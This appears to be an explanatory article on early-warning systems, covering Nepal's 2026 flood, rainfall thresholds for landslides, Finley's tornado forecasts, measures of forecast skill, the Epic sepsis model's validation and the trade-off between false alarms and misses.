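# Early-warning systems built from mathematical models and what they teach about risks from advanced AI

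## What is an early-warning system, and what does its mathematical model do?

An early-warning system combines instruments, calculations, messages and plans to warn people of a danger while they can still act. Governments run such systems for tsunamis, storms, floods and volcanic eruptions. Central banks, health agencies and conflict researchers have built versions for financial crises, epidemics and wars. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now test their models for dangerous abilities with a similar aim. A system's hazard is the dangerous event or process it is meant to warn of.

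The official definition, in the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Early warning system* (2017), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. According to the entry, a failure in any one of them could make the whole system fail. In the latest UN count, given in allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026), 136 countries, or 70 per cent, report having a system that covers several hazards. Disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with more complete systems than in countries with limited ones, but this is a correlation, and countries that can afford good warnings can usually afford sturdier buildings too.

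### From sensor to protective action

*Basic features of the predictive tools of early warning systems* (Greco and Pagano, 2017) describes the parts that most early-warning systems share. Sensors measure the causes of a hazard, such as rain, and their effects, such as rising water pressure inside a slope. A predictive model links causes to effects and estimates how close the monitored system is to failure. Operators issue a warning when this estimate reaches an alarm threshold. The thresholds separate levels of alert, each with its own set of actions. The warning has to reach the people at risk before they can act on it.

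A flood in Nepal on 26 August 2026 strained every part of this chain. A mass of ice and rock probably broke off high in the mountains near the Chinese border, and a wave of water and debris ran down the Bhote Koshi river. The preliminary report *Bhotekoshi–Trishuli Catastrophic Flood* (Chand, Kayastha and colleagues, 2026) lists about 734 confirmed deaths and some 2,500 people still out of contact five days after the flood.

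During the Bhote Koshi disaster in Nepal, the river gauge at the border stopped transmitting at 8:40 am, the next one downstream at 8:50 and a third, at Betrawati, at 9:20, according to National Herald's *Nepal lost critical flood-monitoring stations in Bhote Koshi disaster*. Belbase (2026), in *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system*, points out that all three had last reported levels below the amber warning threshold. A threshold on water level relies on a simple model of a flood, in which the river rises past a marked height upstream before it does its damage further down. That model suits a river swollen by rain, but not a surge of debris that arrives between two readings. The gauge at Devghat, 170 km downstream, survived, but even there the water peaked at 6.57 metres, below the amber level of 7.3.

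The gauges sent no automatic alert, so people had to pass the warning on. Nepal's forecasters learned of the flood at 8:56, sixteen minutes after it crossed the border, when a district office's report reached them through the national disaster authority, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trishuli River Rose 30 Feet In 30 Minutes* (2026). More than 600,000 text messages went out. Phone networks are a weak point in many countries. Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* reports that in June 2026 only 38 countries had a fully working cell-broadcast system, which sends an alert to every phone in a chosen area at once. The last step is the response, which can fail even when the warning is correct. Residents of one Nepali town told The New Indian Express, in *Nepal flood puts a human face on the Himalayas’ rising climate toll*, that they had heard officials with megaphones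 but had expected a minor flood like earlier ones.

### Prediction, probability and detection

The word "warning" covers three different tasks, and people often judge a system by the wrong one. The United States Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors earthquakes, distinguishes them in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. It defines a prediction as one that must state the date and time, place and magnitude of a particular earthquake, which no scientist has ever done for a major one.

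A more modest result is the probability that an event will happen within a given period. For example, the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years is 60 per cent. Seismologists derive most such figures from the average rate of past earthquakes. USGS uses the word "forecast" only for shorter periods, mainly for the aftershocks that follow a large earthquake. In other fields, the word covers any statement of probability about the future.

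The third task is detection. Earthquake early warning, as the USGS uses the term, begins after the fault has slipped, so it doesn't require predicting the earthquake. Instruments near the source detect the shaking, and the system alerts places the waves haven't reached yet, seconds to tens of seconds before they arrive.

Whether a warning succeeded depends on whether it was a prediction or a forecast of probability. In August 1989, after an earthquake south of San Francisco, USGS scientists alerted California's emergency office that a larger shock could follow within five days. None did, but the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake struck the region 69 days after the advisory. If the advisory was a prediction, it was wrong, though it would have been right with a ten-week window. If it meant only that a larger earthquake had become more likely, a single outcome can't confirm or refute it.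 Testing such forecasts takes a long series of them, each with a stated window so that anyone can check whether the event happened in time.

Many warnings give probabilities because the final trigger is a matter of chance. A skier or a falling rock may set off a snow avalanche, and neither can be predicted with instruments. But these triggers cause an avalanche only where deep snow and mild temperatures have already made the slope unstable. As Greco and Pagano explain, avalanche services therefore measure those two conditions, without predicting which slope will slide or when.

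### Lead time and the four outcomes

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. It must be longer than people need to receive the warning and get out of the way. Lead time depends on the stage at which the system detects the hazard. Greco and Pagano distinguish a stage in which conditions build up, a stage in which failure starts and spreads, and a final stage of collapse. In a slow landslide in clay, each stage may last long enough to measure, and a model can work at any of them. In a fast slide of coarse soil, a warning at the last stage comes too late. When only seconds or minutes remain, operators cannot evacuate a neighbourhood, but they can still cut off gas and electricity or close a railway.

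Lead time also varies with distance from the source. Nepal's alert went out 38 minutes after the collapse, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026). Published estimates of the flood's travel time to the border range from about seven to sixteen minutes, which would place the alert between 9:02 and 9:11. By then the water had passed the first two gauges. Betrawati had perhaps ten or fifteen minutes left, and Devghat, where the flood peaked at 4 pm, had most of the day. This fits the account of Binod Parajuli, a senior government hydrologist, who told The Kathmandu Post that the system had failed in Rasuwa, on the border, and may have saved hundreds of lives further downstream. Lead time is longer still across an ocean. After the Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025 in Russia's far east, the first tsunami messages went out within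 ten minutes, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 people in the Galápagos to safety hours before the waves arrived.

Whatever the lead time, a decision to warn or not to warn can end in four ways:

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning issued | Miss | Correct negative |

A record of storms in Puerto Rico shows how hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives depend on one another. *Rainfall-threshold conditions for landslides in a humid-tropical system* covers 256 storms between 1959 and 1991, of which 41 set off tens to hundreds of landslides each. An official who warned of landslides in every storm would have had 41 hits, no misses and 215 false alarms. An official who never warned would have had 41 misses and 215 correct negatives, and been right 84 per cent of the time. A model is worth using if it does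 better than both, and forecasters' measures of accuracy combine these four counts in different ways.

### Three kinds of model

Every warning depends on an idea of how the hazard behaves, which scientists call the model. *How early warnings are made*, a page from the UN's disaster-reduction programme (ISDR), notes that the model may be no more than common sense. It may also be a simulation of the world's weather that needs a large computer. Mathematical models for warning fall into three broad kinds.

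A physical simulation solves equations that describe the process itself. For a landslide, it calculates how rain soaks into a slope, how the water pressure between the grains of soil rises, and whether the soil is still strong enough to resist the pull of gravity. It can apply to conditions that nobody has yet observed, but it needs detailed measurements of the ground and takes time to run. Engineers sometimes avoid the delay by solving the equations beforehand for many possible storms and storing the answers in a chart.

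A statistical model fits a relation between causes and effects to records of past events, without representing the mechanism that links them. The landslide threshold below is an example. Statistical models are quick and need little data to run. Their reliability depends on how many events the records include, how accurate the records are and how well they represent the place where people use the model.

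Like a statistical model, a machine-learned model depends on past records, but the modeller does not choose the form of the relation between inputs and output in advance. Typically, a neural network takes in years of rainfall and river-gauge readings and adjusts many thousands of internal numbers until its output matches the next day's river level. It can capture patterns that a short formula cannot, but its inner workings are harder to check. Early-warning systems often combine kinds of model, for instance by feeding a simulated rainfall forecast into a statistical threshold.

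No early-warning model gives certainty. Greco and Pagano trace a model's errors to incomplete knowledge of the physical system, faulty measurements, the simplifications every model makes, and real randomness in the process. Better instruments and more computing reduce the first three.

### The simplest real case: rain and landslides

In 1980 Nel Caine brought together published records of rainfall that had set off shallow landslides and debris flows, which are fast slurries of soil, rock and water. There were 73 of them, from several parts of the world. He plotted the average intensity of each rainfall against its duration and drew a curve along the lower edge of the points:

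I = 14.82 D^(−0.39)

Here I is the intensity in millimetres per hour and D is the duration in hours. Caine considered the curve best defined for rain lasting between ten minutes and ten days. The threshold is 14.8 mm per hour for one hour of rain, about 6 mm per hour (60 mm in total) for ten hours, and 4.3 mm per hour (103 mm in total) for a full day. Longer rain can therefore cause a landslide at a lower intensity, but more of it has to fall, because the ground drains while the rain continues.

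This curve is easy to turn into a warning system. A rain gauge measures the total rainfall since the storm began, a computer divides it by the hours elapsed, and the operator issues a warning if the average rate is above the curve for that duration. After ten hours, an average of 7 mm per hour would trigger a warning, but 5 mm per hour would not. Applying the same formula to forecast rainfall instead of gauge readings gives some lead time.

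The formula has only two inputs and omits other causes of landslides, such as the steepness of the slope, the type and depth of the soil, the vegetation and the rain of the previous weeks. Bogaard and Greco (2018) discuss the consequences in *Hydrological perspectives on precipitation intensity-duration thresholds for landslide initiation*. Less than 10 mm of rain cannot normally start a landslide, but it can if earlier rain has left the soil nearly saturated. Caine's curve misses such a landslide if the storm lasts longer than about half an hour, because 10 mm is then below the threshold. The curve can also give a false alarm, because dry or well-drained ground may absorb 60 mm in ten hours without moving.

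Local thresholds can differ greatly from the global one. The Puerto Rican study fitted its own curve, I = 91.46 D^(−0.82). For ten hours of rain, this gives a threshold of about 14 mm per hour, more than twice Caine's figure. A ten-hour storm at 10 mm per hour would therefore set off an alarm under the global formula but not under the local one.

Averaging rainfall over a storm can also hide a burst that exceeds the threshold. Suppose 30 mm falls in one hour and 20 mm over the nine hours around it. The ten-hour mean is 5 mm per hour, which is below the ten-hour threshold, but the rain in the wettest hour is twice the one-hour threshold. Whether the system warns therefore depends on when someone decides the storm began. Rain also varies over distances of less than 5 km, and gauges are usually further apart than that, so they may miss the burst that starts a debris flow.

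A deeper limitation is that Caine drew the curve using only rainfall that had caused landslides. Segoni, Piciullo and Gariano (2018), in *A review of the recent literature on rainfall thresholds for landslide occurrence*, describe it as a minimum boundary. Such a boundary doesn't show how often equally heavy rain caused no landslides.

*What does landslide triggering rainfall mean?* (Guthrie, Wasklewicz and colleagues, 2023) estimates how likely landslides are when rainfall reaches Caine's threshold. The researchers took five years of rainfall over 900 square kilometres of Vancouver Island in Canada, divided the area into one-hectare cells, and counted both the cells where landslides occurred and the far greater number where none did. At the threshold, the chance of at least one landslide per 100 square kilometres was about one per cent. An official who warned a district of that size whenever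 rain just reached the threshold would be wrong about 99 times in 100. For the whole study area the chance would be nearer nine per cent, if landslides in different parts of it are independent. The estimate is based on only 50 landslides. Satellite images dated each of them to within 65 days on average, and the researchers assumed that the heaviest rain in that interval caused it, which probably makes the link between intensity and landslides look tighter than it is.

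Researchers have tried to improve the threshold in two ways. Some have drawn lower curves from larger collections of landslides, which reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Others have added a measure of how wet the ground already is. Bogaard and Greco favour adding soil moisture. They cite a slope of volcanic ash in Italy where, across 78 rainfall events, a threshold that included it separated dangerous from harmless storms slightly better than one that did not. Guthrie and colleagues doubt that the added complexity has made thresholds any more accurate. Published research does little to settle the disagreement, because the researchers who proposed the 115 thresholds reviewed by Segoni and colleagues seldom tested them on landslides they had not used to draw the curve.

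## How is the accuracy of a warning system measured?

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began issuing experimental tornado forecasts. Twice a day from March to May he studied the latest weather map and declared conditions in 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He counted "favourable" as a forecast that a tornado would occur, and he reported that more than 95 per cent of his forecasts had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

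| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent. Finley's percentage gives equal credit for correctly forecasting a tornado and correctly forecasting "no tornado", which is easier. Tornadoes occurred on only 1.8 per cent of the occasions, so the easier forecasts made up most of his score.

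A forecaster could raise the percentage correct by discarding warnings at random, including correct ones. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines Finley tossing a coin whenever he was about to forecast a tornado, and issuing the forecast only on heads. He would have had about 14 hits instead of 28 and 37 false alarms instead of 72, and his percentage correct would have risen to 97.4.

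### Measures for yes-or-no warnings

Better measures use only part of the table, or weigh its parts differently. For Finley's forecasts, five common ones come out as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 28 ÷ 51 | 0.549 |
| False alarm ratio | 72 ÷ 100 | 0.72 |
| False alarm rate | 72 ÷ 2,752 | 0.026 |
| Critical success index | 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23) | 0.228 |
| Peirce skill score | 0.549 − 0.026 | 0.523 |

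A forecaster who warned every day would have a perfect hit rate of 1, because the hit rate does not count false alarms. A forecaster can also keep the false alarm ratio low by warning only in the most obvious cases, even though this means missing the other events.

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are easily confused, but they differ enormously for rare events. Finley's 72 false alarms were 72 per cent of his tornado warnings (the ratio) but only 2.6 per cent of the occasions without a tornado (the rate). The ratio measures how often people who receive a warning find that it was false. The rate is low for almost any forecaster who seldom issues warnings, whether skilled or not.

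The critical success index divides the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. It leaves out the correct negatives, so a forecaster gains nothing from thousands of quiet days. Gilbert proposed it in 1884, and meteorologists reinvented it in 1949 as the threat score and again in 1975 under its present name. Gilbert also saw that its main weakness is its dependence on how common the event is. The same formula applied to Finley's "no tornado" forecasts gives 0.966. Gilbert therefore devised a second version that subtracts the hits a forecaster would get by luck. Issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random would have produced about 1.8 hits, and removing these lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.216.

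The philosopher C. S. Peirce published his measure in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser the rest. The score is the infallible forecaster's share, which equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. By this measure, Finley did as well as someone who knew the answer 52 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise. Always warning and never warning both score zero, and the coin-tossing trick halves Finley's score to 0.261.

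For rare events, however, false alarms barely lower the Peirce score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* explains that the large number of correct negatives pulls the score towards the hit rate. If Finley had issued twice as many false alarms, 144 instead of 72, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, while his critical success index would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.14. An agency that judged its forecasters by the Peirce score alone would encourage them to warn too often.

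The climatologist Wladimir Köppen concluded that no single number could express the worth of a forecast. The arithmetic supports this, because even when the total number of forecasts is fixed, it takes three numbers to reconstruct the table, such as the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. A report that gives only one of them leaves out information a user needs.

The counts can also be wrong. Finley counted a forecast as correct only if someone reported a funnel cloud inside the district during the forecast hours. He had just over 800 reporting stations for 18 districts and acknowledged that this was too few. If nobody saw a tornado, a correct forecast of it was counted as a false alarm. Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, and Stephenson attributes most of that excess to the sparse network rather than to poor forecasting.

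### Scores for models that give a number

Finley's yes-or-no forecasts have one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Most modern models produce a number, and operators choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm, ideally by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses. Lowering the threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms, so both rates depend on the threshold as well as the model.

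The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these pairs, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A model that guesses at random follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A better model's curve bends towards the top left corner, where a model would catch every event with no false alarms. The Peirce score of a point on the curve is its height above the diagonal.

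The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all of this in one number. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occasion with an event than to a randomly chosen occasion without one. Suppose a model gives scores of 8 and 5 to two days that bring floods, and scores of 6, 3 and 1 to three days that don't. If each flood day is paired with each day without a flood, the flood day has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

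The AUC lets researchers compare models without agreeing on a threshold. But it includes thresholds that no operator would use. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a model doubled every probability it gave.

Calibration has to be checked separately. A weather service can take all the days on which it forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain and count how many were wet. If the share is close to 30 per cent, and its other probabilities match in the same way, the service is well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gave every district a 1.8 per cent chance of a tornado on every occasion in 1884 would have been perfectly calibrated over the season, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take shelter.

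The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both calibration and how well forecasts separate dangerous occasions from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

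The Brier score shows, as the percentage correct does not, that Finley's maps gave him real information about tornadoes and that he lost much of it by turning it into a plain yes or no. His yes-or-no forecasts amount to probabilities of 100 and 0 per cent, so each of his 95 errors adds a full point and his score is 95/2,803, or 0.034. Never forecasting a tornado scores 0.018, which is better. Köppen noticed that a tornado followed 28 per cent of Finley's tornado forecasts and only 0.9 per cent of the others. If Finley had stated those two probabilities, his score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for giving the base rate every time. This calculation slightly overstates how well he would have done, because it takes the two probabilities from the same season that it scores.

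### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

When an event is rare, most alarms can be false even if the system has a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. For example, an event that happens in one week out of 1,000 will happen 100 times in 100,000 weeks. A system with a hit rate of 90 per cent will catch 90 of those events. If its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, it will also sound an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 weeks without an event. Of its 5,085 alarms, 90 will be correct, or about 1.8 per cent.

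The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate and b the base rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

H × b ÷ [H × b + F × (1 − b)]

There are so many more quiet weeks than dangerous ones that false alarms in even a small percentage of quiet weeks far outnumber the correct alarms. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the operators could expect one event and 50 false alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent instead would hardly help, since still only 2 per cent of alarms would be right.

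A high AUC can hide the fact that many alarms are false when the event is rare. The hit rate describes only the weeks with an event and the false alarm rate only the weeks without one, so neither depends on how common the event is. A yes-or-no alarm with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% therefore always has an AUC of 0.925. If the event happened in one week out of ten, two alarms in three would be right, but that share would be lower for a rarer event.

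An alarm that is wrong 98 times in 100 may still be worth having. When it sounds, the estimated probability of the event rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. That eighteenfold increase could justify a cheap precaution, such as calling in extra staff, but hardly the evacuation of a city.

### How few events limit what anyone can know

Rare events also make the scores uncertain. Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, but his hit rate depends only on the 51 occasions when a tornado occurred. Stephenson calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 percentage points either side of Finley's 55 per cent. The interval for the false alarm rate, which is based on the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, is only about 0.6 of a point either side. More occasions without a tornado would narrow this interval but not the one for the hit rate.

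With fewer events, a score is less certain. By the formula Stephenson uses, a system that caught four events out of five could have a true hit rate from 38 to 96 per cent. If an event happens in one week out of 1,000, collecting as many cases as Finley had would take nearly a thousand years. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Several of Finley's tornadoes may have come from the same storm system, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

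### Testing a model on events it has not seen

Overfitting is another danger when events are scarce. A modeller who adjusts a model until it matches past events will also match some of their accidental features. With five past floods and five adjustable numbers, a modeller can usually reproduce all five floods exactly, even from inputs that have nothing to do with flooding. The model then scores perfectly on the floods used to fit it but fails to predict the next one.

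An out-of-sample test guards against this by scoring the model on events that its makers did not use to build it. The simplest method is to set aside part of the original record. This catches overfitting to individual events, but the data set aside still comes from the same places and instruments and shares any recording errors. A harder test uses new data from somewhere else, preferably collected by people who did not build the model.

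The Epic Sepsis Model is an unusually well-documented example from hospitals. It warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it throughout the stay. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

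Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital, whose records Epic had not used to build it. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the hospital's alarm threshold, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, but flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of all stays. By subtraction, 843 of these alerts were hits and 6,128 were false alarms, so 12 per cent of alerts were correct. The model was correct for about 80 per cent of stays overall, but a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93 per cent. Never issuing a warning would also have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts.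 Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases, and the model already missed two in three. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

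Overfitting is probably not the main reason for the gap either. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Singh criticised Epic for measuring something of little use to a hospital, not for miscalculating.

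Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered by calculating the AUC three times for 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to the patient's discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered treatment or tests before the patient met the criteria. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the data the model uses to predict it. An out-of-sample test won't expose it if the new data contain the same leak.

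Tests elsewhere suggest that Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, from 2026, combines three studies with 922,754 cases and finds an AUC of 0.65. Results differed between hospitals by far more than chance would explain, so even an average over so many cases is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital.

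### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had found in its own tests. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

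Most alerts are still false, despite the improvement. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The base rate accounts for much of that difference. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, yet only 20 per cent of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients in the test.

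These calculations exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the new version can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the hit rate there from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as one forecast. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only the highest score from each patient's stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared the two approaches on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged by patient, the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every correct one. Judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed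 within eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every correct one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner (half of them within about five hours), which leaves less time for a false alert. The size of the effect is less certain. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, over a four-hour window, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Unlike the Boston hospitals, theirs had tuned the model to local patients, which may explain part of the difference.

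## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

The simplest way to weigh misses against false alarms is to compare the price of a precaution with the damage it prevents.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C each time someone takes it, and prevents a loss L if the event happens. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is cheaper when C is less than that, which means when

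p > C/L

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the cost of protective action divided by the loss it prevents. If a shopkeeper can pay $1,000 to put up flood barriers that prevent $20,000 in damage, the ratio is 5 per cent, and the shopkeeper should put them up whenever the chance of a flood is higher than that. Over 100 days with a 10 per cent chance of a flood each day, putting up the barriers every day costs $100,000, while never putting them up costs $200,000 on average, from ten floods. If the daily chance is 3 per cent, the barriers still cost $100,000, but the floods cost only $60,000 on average.

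The factory next door can protect its stock only by closing for the day, which costs 8 and avoids the same loss of 20, so its threshold is 40 per cent. When the forecast is 10 per cent, the shopkeeper should act and the factory should stay open. A single public alarm at 20 per cent would leave the shop unprotected on days with a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and close the factory needlessly on days with a 20 to 40 per cent chance. Publishing the probability lets each of them apply its own threshold, as long as the forecasts are well calibrated.

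The same reasoning picks out the best point on a ROC curve. An extra hit saves L − C, because the user still pays for the precaution, and an extra false alarm costs C. If b is the base rate, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarm rate adds more than this many points to the hit rate:

(1 − b) × C ÷ [b × (L − C)]

The shopkeeper's figure is 5.2 if the river floods on one day in 100, and 53 if it floods on one day in 1,000. The threshold for a rare event therefore has to be much stricter, unless the loss is enormous.

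In practice, the costs of false alarms and misses are hard to estimate. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and valued that time at $2.7 billion a year. A false alarm may also reduce trust in warnings, and a missed tornado may lead to deaths. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, knew of no work that had estimated the costs of both errors, so forecasters have set the threshold without such an estimate.

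### Where the rule breaks down

The cost-loss rule minimises the average cost over many occasions, so it suits only someone who can survive a loss. Under the rule, the shopkeeper ignores a 4 per cent chance of a flood. Over 20 such days, the barriers would cost 20 and floods would cost 16 on average, so ignoring the risk saves money. But the chance of at least one flood in those 20 days is 56 per cent, if the days are independent. If a single flood would bankrupt the shop, the savings on the other days would not rescue it. A loss that nobody can recover from therefore justifies a lower threshold than its monetary cost suggests.

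The rule also treats each occasion separately. A third evacuation in one summer is harder on a family than the first, because they have used up their leave and savings. They may also decide to stay at home. If so, the harm from a false alarm includes some loss of protection at the next warning.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer, included this effect in a 1986 model of fire alarms in buildings. As Sättele, Bründl and Straub, in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, describe it, the benefit depends on the probability that the alarm detects a fire and on the probability that people comply, which in turn depends on how often the alarm is false. Paté-Cornell modelled compliance both as people actually behave and as they would behave if they weighed the odds. Sättele and colleagues measure a system's effectiveness as the share of the risk that it removes.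 In the simplest case, where everyone who complies is safe, that share is

hit rate × compliance rate

A more sensitive alarm can protect fewer people if frequent false alarms lead them to ignore it. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of fires, but goes off so often that only half the occupants leave when it sounds, protects 45 per cent of occupants. A less sensitive alarm that catches 70 per cent of fires, and makes 70 per cent of occupants leave, protects 49 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the more sensitive alarm would protect more people if false alarms hardly affected whether they leave, so choosing a threshold requires evidence about the size of that effect.

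### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

The idea that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings is called the cry-wolf effect. Most research on it looks at tornado warnings in the United States, where about three in four are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, depending on the area and period over which the ratio was measured. A strength of the study is that it counts the harm warnings are meant to prevent. But it did not record how people responded to warnings, so the link to behaviour is an inference, and areas with many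 false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews with households, conducted within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. It examines whether people's actions were related to their county's false alarm ratio over three years. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

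The same interviews cast doubt on the obvious explanation, that false alarms make people lose faith in warnings. People's impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict whether they acted, and their county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict those impressions once the researchers allowed for other factors. Many people seem not to have noticed the false alarms, so they can hardly have lost faith because of them, at least not consciously. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official ratio was over 50 per cent in most of the counties.

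The sample is also weaker than 804 interviews would suggest. Only 11 per cent of the households approached took part. Everyone in a county shares one false alarm ratio, so the interviews supply at most 17 different values of it. The events ranged from warnings with no tornado to tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest damage rating, and the analysis did not adjust for this. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their own results.

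Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action after a tornado alert. A ten-point increase in the ratio went with 3 to 6 per cent higher odds of acting, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Judging by the reported significance levels, the 18 per cent fall that Trainor and colleagues found for the same increase lies well outside the margin of error. The two studies therefore conflict, and sample size does not explain why.

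Differences in design might explain why the two studies disagree. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, without the telephone study's strict time limit, and people may misremember what they did. False alarm ratios in their counties averaged about 87 per cent, so few respondents lived anywhere with reliable warnings. If people stop paying attention once the ratio reaches somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent, a survey in such places would miss the change. Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, the opposite of what the fable predicts.

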